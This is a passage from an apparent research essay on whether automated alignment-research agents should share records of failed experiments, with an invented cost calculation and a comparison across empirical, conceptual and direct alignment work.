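or about 1 in 3,000. If the first agent's verdict stops the other four from trying, the chance of losing the idea is 20%.

An accurate record can also mislead if it comes from different conditions. Wang and colleagues give an example involving Muon, an optimiser that had improved results in several settings. A simple statistical method, which relies on the most similar past experiments, predicted that a variant of Muon would help in a new setting too. But the standard recipe there already used Muon, and the variant made the results worse. Claude had predicted the decline almost exactly without any records.

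This example involves records of success, but a list of failures could mislead in the same way. The example also shows that the damage depends on how the reader uses the record. Claude did better with records from other settings than with none, but the simple method, given those same records, did worse than Claude did with none. A language model can take differences between settings into account if the record describes them.

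These risks are a good reason to treat an entry as evidence rather than a ban. Two entries should count as separate evidence only if the attempts used independently written code, and preferably different models. A team could also withhold the record from a few agents, so that they might still try an idea the others have dismissed.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how the waste from repeated failures compares with the harm from wrong records. All the figures are invented. Suppose that one approach has failed a test, and 100 agents are now proposing ideas. Each has a 20% chance of proposing this approach again, and a test costs $40. Without a record, the expected cost of the repeats is

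100 × 0.20 × $40 = $800

A record costs $5 to write and 50 cents for each of 100 agents to read, or $55 in total. If the record is wrong, everyone misses a discovery worth $5,000.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 100 × 0.20 × $40 | $800 |
| Record with a 5% chance of being wrong | $55 + 0.05 × $5,000 | $305 |
| Record with a 20% chance of being wrong | $55 + 0.20 × $5,000 | $1,055 |

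The record is worthwhile at a 5% error rate but not at 20%. The two policies cost the same when the error rate is

($800 − $55) / $5,000 = 14.9%

This assumes that every agent that thinks of the approach would test it, that the record stops all of them, and that without a record someone would make the discovery. It also counts every repeated test as waste, even one that leads to a discovery. Counting repeats as waste only when the approach really is a dead end lowers the threshold to about 13%.

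Whether the record is worthwhile depends heavily on the price of a test. At $8 per test, close to the cost of the half-hour trials, the repeats would waste only $160, so the record would save money only if the error rate were below about 2%. At $400 per test, the repeats would waste $8,000, more than the discovery is worth, so the record would save money at any error rate. But expensive experiments may also lead to more valuable discoveries, which would make mistakes more costly.

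Checking an entry before sharing it can make a large difference. Suppose that the team spends another $40 to repeat the test, and that a repeat has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good approach. If its errors are independent of those in the first test, the chance that the record is still wrong falls from 20% to 4%, and the expected cost is

$55 + $40 + 0.04 × $5,000 = $295

If the second test reuses code with the same bug, the error rate stays at 20% and the cost rises to $1,095. Checking therefore helps only if the second test can err in different ways from the first. Researchers also need to know how often agents' failure records are wrong, which nobody appears to have measured.

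### Where records matter most

The trade-off differs between kinds of alignment work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments towards a given goal. Conceptual research means working out what the goal should be and how to measure progress towards it. Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data.

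Empirical research will probably produce the most failures, because agents can run so many experiments. Cotton-Barratt expects much of this research's automation to follow from the automation of AI research in general. Records of the experiments are easy to collect, and later experiments can correct many of the mistakes in them. The case for detailed records is strongest where experiments are slow or expensive. For half-hour trials, a shared table of results with links to the code may be enough.

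Conceptual research has fewer attempts to record, but each record may matter more. As Cotton-Barratt points out, this work lacks a verifiable signal of progress, so an agent that proposes a refuted scheme may not get a low score. Cotton-Barratt also counts the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that a flaw in a metric can spread to all the later research that optimises for it. A record of how an earlier metric failed could therefore prevent many misleading experiments. The lack of feedback also makes a mistaken refutation hard to notice, so each record should include the full argument and its assumptions for experts to check.

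In direct work, the main harm from repeating a failure may be a less safe AI system. A method can also achieve its stated aim but cause harm elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cite research in which training a model to behave consistently reinforced misaligned tendencies it already had. When they applied their agents to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agents work on all ten problems together and rejected any solution that made one of the problems significantly worse. Records of this kind of work should list side effects along with the target score, and the exact model version, since the next version may respond differently.
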